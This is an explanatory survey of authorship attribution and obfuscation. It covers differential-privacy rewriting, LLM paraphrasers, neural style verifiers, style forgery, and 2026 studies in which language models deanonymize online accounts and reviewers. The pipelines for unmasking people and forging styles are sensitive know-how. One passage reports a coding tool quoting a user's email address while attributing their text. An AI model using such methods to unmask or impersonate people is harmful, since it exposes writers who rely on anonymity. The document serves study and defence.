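With a privacy budget of about 34.5 (and a tiny allowance for outputs that break the bound), an adaptive attributor's score on film reviews fell from 0.85 to 0.20, and the sentiment score fell from 0.58 to zero. In one review, the program changed "did" to "didn't" in "i did think the acting was pretty decent". The rewriting had wiped out the reviewers' opinions, even though the ceiling on attribution accuracy among ten candidates was still practically 100% at that budget.

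A variant split the list of numbers into a content part and an author part, and added noise only to the author part. It protected the author about as well (attributor score 0.22) and kept much more of the sentiment (0.39). But it has no proof of privacy, because nobody can show that the content part is free of traces of the author.

### Sampling a paraphrase

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score u, then picks one with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where T is the temperature. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the top-scoring token, and raising the temperature makes the other tokens more likely. This formula has the same form as step 3 of SynTF, so ordinary sampling from a language model already satisfies differential privacy with some budget.

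Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, used this fact in the simplest possible way. Their method, DP-Prompt, asks a language model to paraphrase a document and publishes the answer. If all scores lie between b₁ and b₂ and the paraphrase has n tokens, the budget is

2n(b₂ − b₁) / T.

Changing the original text can change a token's score u by at most b₂ − b₁. This changes e^(u/T) by a factor of at most e^((b₂−b₁)/T), and the sum that normalizes these values into probabilities can change by up to the same factor, which is why the bound includes a 2. The n comes from adding the bounds for all n tokens.

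If scores span a range of 10, for example, a 100-token paraphrase generated at a temperature of 1.5 has a privacy budget of 1,333. Reducing the budget to 5 would require a temperature of 400. The top-scoring token would then be only 2.5% more likely than the lowest-scoring one, so the output would be a string of random tokens.

Utpala and colleagues' results for Flan-T5, a small open model, show the trade-off at more ordinary temperatures. The figures are F-measures for film reviews by ten people. The researchers clipped the model's word scores to a fixed range, as the privacy proof requires, and trained the attributor on the paraphrases. Guessing would score about 0.1 for the author and 0.5 for sentiment.

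| Temperature | Author | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 1.75 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

By the time the author is nearly safe, the reader can no longer tell whether the reviewer liked the film.

ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, preserved meaning better. At a temperature of 1.5, its paraphrases kept the sentiment and read well, though at 2.0 it produced phrases like "my oil change was nowhere caplow". According to the paper's abstract, author identification on the film reviews fell by 46% for an attributor trained on originals and by 26% for an adaptive one. Those attributors worked from a numerical summary of each review. For attributors that read the text itself, the falls were 54% and only 10%, leaving the adaptive one with a score of about 0.89. Its score fell by 24% on business reviews from Yelp.

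The proof explains little of these falls. OpenAI doesn't reveal ChatGPT's scores, so nobody outside the company can calculate the privacy budget. A writer also has to send the private text to OpenAI. Utpala and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats the purpose of a guarantee meant to work without trusting anyone.

Mattern and colleagues had tried the same idea a year earlier with GPT-2, which they trained to paraphrase. Against an adaptive attributor, it did better than word noise that preserved a similar amount of meaning. But when they increased the noise by lowering ε from 10 to 0.05 per word, the attributor's score on the film reviews fell only from 0.66 to 0.62, which suggests that the rewording protected the authors and the noise added little. The program they ran also probably didn't meet the stated guarantee at the lower setting. The guarantee assumes that the model's word scores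 lie between 0 and 1, and an ε of 0.05 corresponds to a temperature of 20, so the most likely word could be at most 5% more probable than the least likely. The output should therefore have been gibberish, but by their measure it was more fluent than the original reviews.

The text rewriter ADePT was also claimed to be differentially private, but Habernal (2021) checked its mathematics in *When differential privacy meets NLP* and found that the claim was wrong. Few users could find such an error in a proof, though readers can judge a bad paraphrase for themselves.

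### Work in 2025 and 2026

Noise on single words has remained popular despite these objections. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) examines another weakness, that a language model can use context to reconstruct the words that the noise replaced. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) compares ways of dividing a text into pieces and sharing the budget among them. Its sample outputs include "i marries lame through to water flow who punished to actual damages". However the budget is divided, its total still limits how much meaning the output can preserve.

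Arnold (2026), in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, measured how rewriting by language models changes style. Arnold ran 9,691 web documents, from personal blogs to legal terms, through two programs with privacy budgets from 10 to 250 and counted 67 grammatical features. The rewrites from both programs had fewer personal pronouns, direct questions and references to time and place, and lively or persuasive writing became more neutral and informational. The output of one program, a GPT-2 paraphraser, stayed far from the original style even with hardly any noise, probably because the model had picked up the style of the paraphrases it was trained on.

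A flatter style should help to hide an author, but Arnold didn't test attribution. Distance from the original is the wrong thing to measure, because an adaptive attributor compares the rewritten text with the candidates' writing after the same treatment. If rewriting removes half of everyone's pronouns, the person who used the most may still use the most.

### The best possible accuracy for two authors

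What matters, then, is how much the rewritten texts of different authors differ from one another. For two equally likely authors there is an exact formula. Suppose a program can produce only three texts, with these probabilities:

| Rewritten text | If A is the author | If B is the author | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | either |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |

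The best possible attributor names whichever author makes the text more probable. It is right with probability ½ · (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4), or 60%. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the differences between the two columns, here ½ · (0.2 + 0 + 0.2), or 0.2. It runs from 0 for identical columns to 1 for columns that never overlap. In general,

best possible accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2.

When TV is zero, no attributor can do better than a coin toss, however it was trained. Differential privacy is one way to keep TV small. A privacy budget of 1 limits the accuracy of telling two authors apart to 73%, so TV can't exceed 0.46. But a program could also achieve a small TV between two particular people without meeting the strict definition of differential privacy, which covers all possible texts. An obfuscator can therefore be safe without a proof, but the writer has no way of knowing that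 it is.

### What more text adds

The formula describes a single text. If the analyst has several texts and knows that one person wrote them all, small differences accumulate. Suppose some habit survives in 55% of A's rewritten posts and 45% of B's, and the posts are otherwise indistinguishable and independent of one another. TV is 0.1, so one post allows an accuracy of 55%. Counting the habit over many posts does much better:

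| Posts | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

Halving a small total variation distance roughly quadruples the number of posts the analyst needs. With enough independent text, the analyst can detect any nonzero difference.

Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, cite a Reddit experiment that found the same growth with undisguised comments. The attributor ranked the right author among its top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment and 93% with 16. To try to slow this growth, they have a language model write several versions of each post, and their program picks the combination that makes one half of an account's posts look unlike the other half and more like posts by other people.

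In a test with 250 Reddit users, Ma and colleagues scored the attributor on a scale where 100 means it always ranks the right account first. Against the best version of the program, the attributor scored 2.2 with a single post and 39.8 with 16. Against two obfuscators that rewrite each post separately, it scored 54.7 and 92.7 with 16 posts. Planning the posts together weakened the accumulation of evidence across posts but didn't stop it, and Ma and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attributors to future work. An optional step adds noise to the choice of a summary for each post, but its formal guarantee covers only that choice, not the posts the program then generates.

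### The dispute over detecting AI-written text

The same mathematics was at the center of a dispute in 2023 over whether anyone can reliably detect text written by AI. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on a detector's AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect):

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

where TV is now the distance between human and AI writing. If TV is 0.1, even the best detector has an AUC of no more than 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that as language models learn to imitate people more closely, TV will shrink and reliable detection will become harder and harder.

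*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the formula but argues that the conclusion is too pessimistic, because a detector often has more than one text to examine. For example, someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. The TV between two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as they grow, and the number of texts needed for a given AUC rises in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is measured between single texts. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, presents both results and agrees with Chakraborty and colleagues.

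The two results are compatible because one assumes a fixed amount of text and improving models, while the other assumes fixed models and a growing amount of text. Which matters more depends on whether TV shrinks faster than the evidence grows, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

Sadasivan and colleagues note that their limit holds for any two sources of text, including one person's writing and a model trained to mimic it. It therefore applies to two authors who use the same obfuscator. As with unmasking, a single short memo is safer than years of posts under one pseudonym. The reason here is that each post adds evidence. Using a new pseudonym for each post helps only if nothing else connects the posts.

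Authorship attribution differs from AI detection in ways that favor the writer. The best possible attributor has to know how likely each author is to write any given text. To estimate this for a public language model, an analyst can draw as many samples as needed, but a suspect may have left only a few thousand words. The suspect's posts also aren't independent. Someone who writes about one subject for a month repeats the same words because of the subject rather than habit, so evidence grows more slowly than in the table.

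But TV also measures differences in content. If A writes about tax law and B about football, the distance between their rewritten texts will stay close to 1 as long as a reader can tell the topic of each, even if the program removes every trace of style.

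## Rewriting by language models against neural attributors (2018 to 2026)

A privacy budget small enough to protect an author destroys most of the message, so most developers of obfuscators have worked without a proof of privacy and tried to defeat existing attributors. Newer attributors use neural networks that learned to represent style from the writing of very many people. Obfuscators, which used to swap words, now rewrite whole sentences.

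### Style learned from a million writers

*Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, the best known of these networks. LUAR converts several short pieces by one person into a single list of numbers. One version was trained on the Reddit comments of a million users.

The network learns by contrastive training, which is common to most methods of this kind, according to *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023). Each training step uses a batch of texts that includes at least two by the same person. Starting from one text by author A, the network computes its cosine similarity s to each of the others. The similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A common version of the training then minimises

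−log( e^(s₊/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) )

where s₊ is the similarity to A's other text, the sum runs over all the other texts in the batch, and τ is a fixed number. In this made-up example τ is 0.1, and each text's share is its part of the sum.

| Compared with A's first text | Similarity before | Share before | Similarity after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's second text | 0.6 | 72.7% | 0.7 | 95.0% |
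| B's text | 0.5 | 26.8% | 0.4 | 4.7% |
| C's text | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.2% |

The quantity falls from 0.32 to 0.05. Lowering it pulls A's two texts together and pushes each of the other texts away with a force proportional to its share. At the start, the push on B's text is about 55 times as strong as the push on C's, because the network comes close to misattributing B's text to A.

Once trained, LUAR can compare texts by people it has never seen, whereas a support vector machine has to be trained on each new suspect. An analyst uses LUAR to compute a list of numbers for each text, then measures the distance between the lists, usually as 1 minus the cosine similarity. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested this on reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 Amazon reviewers. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average,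 and two by different people were 0.371 apart. A distance of 0.265 best separated the two kinds of pair, and the AUC was 0.96. This is an impressive result for a network trained on Reddit, especially as no reviewer in the collection wrote twice about the same category of product.

Transfer doesn't always work this well. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *New Repo* (2023) describes the original experiments, which tested transfer between Amazon reviews, fan fiction and Reddit. Later results on office emails were much worse.

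LUAR is free to download, so writers can use it to measure how far a draft has moved from their usual style. A rewriting program can make the same measurement thousands of times during training.

### Obfuscators that rewrite sentences

A4NT, which Shetty, Schiele and Fritz published in 2018, was an early attempt to train a rewriter against a classifier. It mainly hid attributes such as age and gender. One network rewrites sentences while a second is trained to detect the attribute in the result, and the two train against each other. To keep the first from producing nonsense, the training also requires that the original sentence can be recovered from the rewritten one. Unlike in most of the experiments so far, the classifier adapts to the disguise, but only during training. An analyst can still collect the finished program's output and train a classifier on it.

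JAMDEC (2024) needs no such training. It picks out the key words of a sentence, has the language model GPT-2 XL write many new sentences that contain them, and discards those that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. GPT-2 XL is small enough to run on a writer's own computer, so the secret text can stay there.

Other systems use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by scoring the outputs it tries. In *Keep It Private* (2024), Bao and Carpuat scored a language model's rewrites on meaning, readability and how well they hid the author from a network of LUAR's type. If two rewrites of a post score 0.8 and 0.4, training makes the model more likely to produce the wording of the first and less likely to produce that of the second. TAROT, the program that did best at hiding film reviewers, was trained in a similar way. AuthorMist (2025) used the same approach against detectors of AI-written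 text.

The risk is the one that undid Mutant-X. What a program learns from one network's scores may not fool a different network.

### StyleRemix, step by step

*StyleRemix* (2024) treats style as a set of separate elements, such as length and formality, and changes the ones that give the author away:

1. Collect parallel texts, in which the same passage appears in versions that differ in one element, such as a formal and an informal one. There are 16 of these collections, and people checked them.
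2. Train a small add-on to a language model for each collection, so that one add-on makes text more formal, another makes it shorter, and so on.
3. Measure the author's style and find the elements in which it differs most from other people's.
4. Switch on the add-ons that push those elements the other way, at a chosen strength, and have the model rewrite the text.

The add-ons use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to adjust a large model. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a table of weights W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Corrections of this kind can be added up, so a text that should become both shorter and more formal passes through

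W + a₁B₁A₁ + a₂B₂A₂

where a₁ and a₂ set the strength of each change.

*StyleRemix* automates what Anonymouth's users had to do by hand. Writers can also see which elements of their style it has changed, whereas a model trained on LUAR's scores gives them no explanation for its changes. *StyleRemix* beat a range of other obfuscators overall, in both automatic tests and human evaluations, on four kinds of writing, including presidential speeches and fiction.

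Such a comparison ranks obfuscators, but it doesn't measure how well the best of them would work against an analyst who has the same 16 add-ons and trains on the program's output, as Zhai and colleagues trained on Mutant-X's. Step 3 may also leave the kind of clue that Le and colleagues found in Anonymouth's targets.

Some tools combine several methods. Dilworth's *Occluded Oculus* (2026) chained together translation, paraphrasing, a language model writing as an invented person, and invisible or look-alike characters. These special characters were the most effective part in a test on a single essay with three candidate authors, but Dilworth acknowledges that ordinary text cleaning removes them.

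### A government programme for both sides

The US intelligence community has funded research on both attribution and protection against it in one programme. IARPA, its research agency, launched HIATUS (Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure) in September 2022 (ODNI, *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology*, 2022). According to IARPA's *HIATUS* (2024), the agency wants to trace disinformation campaigns, spot counterintelligence risks and protect writers whom attribution would endanger.

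*IARPA's HIATUS Program* (Price, 2022) lists the programme's three parts from the original call. Teams first build a representation of style that places each author's texts close together, even across different types of text. They then use it both to attribute texts and to disguise who wrote them. They must also be able to explain both uses to a person, which is hard with networks like LUAR.

Funding attribution and obfuscation together could let each side respond to the other's new methods, which PAN's competitions did not allow. However, these announcements set out aims and give no scores for one side against the other. Building both on a shared representation also has a weakness, because a disguise that moves a text within that representation may look safe but fail against an outside analyst who measures something else.

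### Paraphrasing against one verifier

Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025), in *Masks and Mimicry*, tested how well ready-made language models hide an author's identity. They used BigBird, a neural verifier, to predict whether two texts of about 250 tokens had the same author. For each pair that BigBird matched correctly, they had a language model rewrite one text and counted how often the prediction changed.

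| Rewriter | Fan fiction | Celebrities' tweets |
|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, a summarising model | 6% | – |
| DIPPER, a paraphrasing model | 80% | 54% |
| Mistral, told simply to paraphrase | 23% | 90% |
| Mistral, told to plan and to change at most 30% | 83% | 92% |

Mistral is an open model with 7 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2025, so almost anyone can carry out this attack. The plain prompt's success rate was 23% on one collection and 90% on the other, which shows that a success rate on one kind of text is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

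The best prompt seems to have worked partly by removing details. In Alperin and colleagues' example, a burst of light engulfs Voldemort and his followers and makes them vanish. Mistral's version omits the light and the followers, leaving only "the enemy's demise". Mistral also rewrote far more than 30% of that sentence. When the researchers controlled how much of each story was paraphrased, the verifier remained effective until the share reached 50% to 60%. A writer who wants to keep most of their own sentences would therefore get little protection.

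Nobody retrained the verifier on paraphrased text, though other experiments have shown that such retraining can make a large difference. The next section covers tests of paraphrases against the strongest models of 2026.

### Two findings on imitation

Imitating a particular person's style is harder than hiding one's own, because the text has to resemble one author's writing, not just differ from another's. Criminals can also use imitation, as Jamie Starbuck did when he sent emails in his wife Debbie's name for almost three years after murdering her. He added semicolons because he had noticed that she liked them, but forensic linguists saw that the two placed them differently within sentences.

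Alperin and colleagues used a language model to rewrite fan fiction in the style of five prolific authors, and found that BigBird often attributed the results to those authors. Zeng and Nini (2026) found that prompting a language model to impersonate an author does not evade authorship verification methods.

| | Alperin and colleagues | Zeng and Nini |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral, Mixtral and an adapted GPT-2 | GPT-4o |
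| Method | Prompts with retrieved samples; for GPT-2, extra training | Four kinds of prompt with samples |
| People imitated | Five fan fiction authors | Writers of emails, text messages and tweets |
| Texts rewritten | About 300 stories per target | One text per genre |
| Verifiers | One neural network | Three neural and three statistical |
| Measure | Share of correct "different authors" answers reversed | Strength of the evidence, and change in the rejection rate |
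| Result | 50% reversed with Mistral, 55% with Mixtral | Verifiers mostly rejected the imitations |

The abstract of *Masks and Mimicry* gives a success rate of 78%, but that is for a single author, in a test where Mistral saw one story by the target. The five figures for that test are nearly identical to those for GPT-2 in another table (50, 37, 52, 11 and 78% against 50, 30, 52, 11 and 77%). That looks like a mix-up, so the averages are a better guide.

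Zeng and Nini used the log-likelihood ratio, a measure that courts favor:

log( probability of this score if the author is the same / probability if the authors differ ).

If a score occurs in 2% of pairs of texts by the same author and 20% of pairs by different authors, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 and its base-10 logarithm is −1. A negative value is evidence against the claimed author. Nearly all of GPT-4o's imitations got negative values. A one-line instruction did about as well as a procedure in which the model drafted three plans, voted on them, wrote five versions and voted again.

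Differences in model strength can't explain the disagreement, because the more successful attacks used the weaker models. Extra training doesn't explain it either, since Mistral did slightly better with prompts alone than GPT-2 did with training.

The choice of verifier probably matters most. One of Zeng and Nini's six, a neural network called AdHominem, gave inconclusive scores near zero. If they had tested only that one, their conclusion would have been much less comforting. BigBird also had only about 250 tokens on each side, while Zeng and Nini's verifiers had about 2,000 tokens of known writing and 500 of disputed writing in the tweets.

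How success is measured also contributes. With a threshold of 0.29, an imitation that raises BigBird's score from 0.28 to 0.30 counts as a complete success, but it would barely change an average log-likelihood ratio. The average can also hide a minority of successful imitations, though Zeng and Nini's rejection rates suggest there were few. Running the rewritten fan fiction through all six of the other verifiers would be an easy and direct test.

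### Rejected for the wrong reason

Some of Zeng and Nini's verifiers rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than real writing by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher, in relative terms, for the imitations. This gap partly reflects LUAR's poor performance on human writing. Because a rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR rejected at most 59% of genuine different-author pairs (1/1.69) and wrongly matched at least 41% of them.

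Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR was partly detecting AI-generated text. People reuse favorite words and stock phrases, and GPT-4o varied its vocabulary more than the people it imitated. A verifier can reject a text because it is unlike any person's writing, without detecting anything specific to the supposed author.

This kind of robustness may not last. An imitator could ask for more repetition or change the model's settings, which Zeng and Nini left at their defaults. If the person being imitated starts writing with the help of a language model, an imitation that sounds like a machine would no longer stand out. The results also call for caution because each genre was tested by rewriting only one text by one person, whose style may have been easy or hard to turn into the others'.

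Newer models did not do much better when Gupta and Ishihara tested them. For each of 100 Amazon reviewers with especially consistent styles, they gave three of that person's reviews to six models available in January 2026 and asked for a new one on a different kind of product. They counted an imitation as successful if LUAR put it within 0.265 of the real reviews. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded, while Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%. On average, these five models' imitations were further from the target than a review by a random other person would be.

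Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. Its 200 reviews from the simple prompt contained 743 sentences taken word for word from the samples, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". When Gupta and Ishihara compared one half of each person's real reviews with the other half, they found only 58 such repeats. Gemini still copied 690 sentences when a second prompt forbade copying. An analyst with the same samples would find the copied sentences with a simple text search, but a fraud victim would not run one.

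Consistent reviewers were easier to imitate, but being unusual made no difference. The first result is partly due to how imitation was measured, because if someone's reviews differ widely from one another, no new text can be close to all of them, however good the imitation.

### Forging a model's style

These imitators all worked from prompts or a few samples, and none practised against a verifier. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), shows that such practice can help, although its targets were language models. Classifiers can tell which model wrote a text, which helps to catch a service that charges for an expensive model and secretly runs a cheap one. Such classifiers were right 86% of the time on summaries by Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT. The paper's program, ForgePrint, rewrites one model's summary to look like another's.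 A large model tries many rewrites, a practice classifier picks those that look most like the target, and a small model learns to produce similar ones in a single step. The classifiers used for the final test, which ForgePrint had never queried, named the intended target 60.8% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the best earlier method. Two versions trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the large model's examples, reached only about 25%. Claude was the hardest to forge, at 40%.

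The classifiers were not trained on forged summaries, so they again had no chance to adapt to the forger. Even adding one possible answer to the classifier lowered ForgePrint's success rate. On news articles, the rate fell from 70% to 41% when the added answer was "Gemma", the family of open models that ForgePrint is built on, and to 48% when it was Qwen, another open model. After Yuan and colleagues gave ForgePrint extra training on a different task, passing off Gemma's own summaries as a commercial model's, it succeeded 68% of the time against the classifier that could answer "Gemma".

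Forging a person's writing this way would be harder, because a forger can generate as many samples of Claude's writing as the budget allows but is limited to what a colleague has written. Still, the failure of prompting is little evidence of what a forger could achieve with a practice verifier and several hundred emails.

### A crowd to hide in

Language models make people's writing more alike, which may give some cover to a writer who doesn't need to imitate anyone in particular. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning hardly changed, but the variance of a score for writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, according to the paper's abstract. In the twelve main tests, it fell eleven times, twice by a little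 less than 21%, and rose once, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the research abstracts. They also found that variety on Reddit, in local news and in research abstracts had declined since ChatGPT's release, though many other things changed in those years.

Variance is a squared quantity, so a fall of 21% to 50% brings texts only 11% to 29% closer together on this measure. This makes writers harder to tell apart only if the differences between them shrink more than the variation within each person's texts. Suppose A's texts average 20 words per sentence and B's 26, with a standard deviation of 3 for each person. Assuming a bell curve, an attributor that draws the line at 23 is right 84% of the time. If rewriting shrinks all differences by 30%, the averages are 4.2 words apart and the standard deviation is 2.1, so an attributor that adjusts its line is still right 84% of the time. If only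 the gap between A and B shrinks by 30%, accuracy drops to 76%. Sourati and colleagues measured the variance across all texts together, which doesn't separate the two cases.

In their other experiment, they trained classifiers to guess personal traits from people's original texts, then applied them to the polished versions. The F-measure for gender fell from 0.69 to 0.62, where guessing would score 0.50, so nearly two thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing survived. For age group, only about a fifth did (0.35 to 0.26, with guessing at 0.24). Predicting traits is not the same as identifying an author, but the results suggest that polishing makes authors harder to identify without removing all traces of their style.

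Polishing by a language model may blur the signs of an author's age, gender and politics less for an analyst who adapts to it. Polished texts tended to look as if older people, men and Democrats had written them. This shift misleads a classifier trained on original texts, but one trained on polished texts could correct for it.

Rewriting a text with a language model can also narrow the list of suspects if the model can be identified. Gupta and Ishihara's classifiers could tell which of the six models had written a review, or whether a person had, about 87% of the time. Polishing a leaked memo with a popular model hides its writer among everyone who uses that model, but if only one of 20 suspects uses it, leaving the memo alone would have been safer.

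## Language models that name an author from a single text (2026)

The attribution methods described so far all needed writing samples from the suspects. By late 2026, general-purpose language models could often name the author of a text without being given samples, because their training data already included much of what that person had written online.

*On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) had set the earlier benchmark for scale. Its program took three posts from a blog and searched for the rest of that blog among 100,000. It chose correctly about 20% of the time, and the right blog was among its top 20 guesses in 35% of cases. The program had samples from every candidate, an average of 20 posts each according to Dark Reading's *How Anonymous Are Your Online Posts?* When it answered only if its confidence was fairly high, more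 than 80% of its answers were right, and it still identified about 10% of the bloggers.

Posts from one blog tend to share a subject and a tone, which made attribution easier. The researchers also collected about 2,000 pairs of blogs by the same people to test attribution across different settings, as they explained in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). They thought changing one's style by hand was still an effective defence "for now", a remark quoted in Slashdot's *Anonymous Cowards, Deanonymized*.

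### Matching people by what they mention

Posts also contain facts about the person who wrote them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to match accounts mainly by such facts:

1. A model reads each account's posts and summarises the details that could identify the person, such as a city, a job or an unusual hobby.
2. A neural network turns each summary into a list of numbers, and the program finds the candidates whose lists are closest.
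3. A second model compares the closest candidates (100 of them in the main test) and picks one or none. A stronger model checks the choice.
4. The program discards matches whose confidence score falls below a threshold.

In the main test, the researchers tried to match the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people to their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These people had publicly linked their two accounts, so the researchers knew the right answers. Before the test, the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. In the table, recall is the share of people matched correctly, and precision is the share of proposed matches that are right.

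| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, without step 3 or neural search | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Steps 1 and 2 only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Recall at 90% precision rose to 68% with only 1,000 candidates and to 82% with 100. In their abstract, Lermen and colleagues report up to 68% recall at this precision, compared with nearly 0% for the best method that didn't use a language model to match people.

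The older method, adapted from a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public ones, compared 332 attributes such as employers, schools and programming languages, not writing style. Its near-total failure therefore does not show how well an attributor like LUAR, which compares styles, would have done on the same accounts.

Style played a small part in the new method too. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into two sets at least a year apart and tried to match each user across the sets. They instructed the model to leave traits such as a sarcastic or informal tone, which too many people share, out of its summaries and to look for cities, professions and specific interests. The program still matched a third of the users at 99% precision. Someone who disguised the style of every sentence but kept mentioning the same town and profession would have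 gained little.

Facts about an author accumulate across posts, as habits of style do. In a test that used only opinions about films, the program matched 3% of the users who had discussed one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts in public are probably easier to find than people who are hiding. Still, in a separate experiment, a language model with web access identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of only one to four dollars per user. An analyst could also combine both kinds of evidence. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a program that searches for candidates and samples of their writing, then gives a language model measurements of style, such as word length, to use in its comparison.

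### One text and no suspects

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave a language model a single text and asked who wrote it, without providing candidate authors, writing samples or web access. The model had to list its observations, with quotations, and then give a name and a confidence between 0 and 1, even if it was unsure.

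Models had seemed bad at this only months earlier. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) first let models freely name a paper's authors from its title and abstract. The answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse, so the researchers gave the models five candidates to choose from.

Desai and colleagues used 18,677 texts. The largest set was 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Co-author Hal Daumé III, who had been program co-chair of the conference, ran this part alone so that nobody else on the team saw the reviews. The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right person. Fable and Opus are versions of Anthropic's Claude.

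| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Private reviews by six people | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Public journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
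| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

Picking a name at random from a list of the ICML reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time, and the models didn't have the list. The 55.4% figure counts answers with abbreviated first names or missing middle names as correct, and exact matching lowers it to 50.1%. The score for papers is somewhat generous, because naming any one of a paper's authors counted as correct.

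The Reddit comments were unusually long, at least 200 words each, and came from 32 communities where people write at length, mostly about technical and academic subjects. Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, so a one-line comment is probably much harder to attribute than the texts tested.

### Could the models have memorised the texts?

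A model could name a reviewer from memory if its training data included a signed copy of the review. This is not possible for the ICML reviews, because neither their text nor their authorship was ever public. The same is true of all but 19 of the private reviews, and those 19 are online without the reviewer's name.

For the other four sets, Desai and colleagues used texts published after 22 September 2026, the day Opus 5.5 came out. They consider a text completely safe to test on only if it is newer than the model's release, because companies may go on training a model after its stated knowledge cutoff. The texts don't quite meet that standard for Fable 5.2, which has a stated cutoff of June 2026 but came out in November, about ten days after the last of them had been collected. The ICML result is therefore the stronger evidence for Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 named the user behind 17% of the Reddit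 comments, even though it could not have seen any of the new texts in training.

The researchers also sent the texts through programming interfaces rather than chat apps. In an early trial with Claude Code, a coding tool, the model had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written.

### Who is exposed

The models do need earlier writing by the same person. On Reddit, accuracy rose steeply with the number of posts and comments a user had made in the same community over a year.

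| Posts and comments in a year | Number of texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Active users also contributed more texts to the test, which raises the overall score. If each user counts equally, Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit falls from 31% to 24%. Among the stories, the model named every author whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on the book-review site Goodreads, and 4% of authors with no profile there.

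Nobody outside the companies that make these models can search their training data, so Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate how familiar it was from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it had rated 0 and 76% of those it had rated 3. For Opus 5.5 on Reddit, the rating predicted whether the model would name the author better than the amount of posting did (an AUC of 0.89 against 0.78). People can therefore roughly gauge their own exposure by asking a model how familiar it is with their name.

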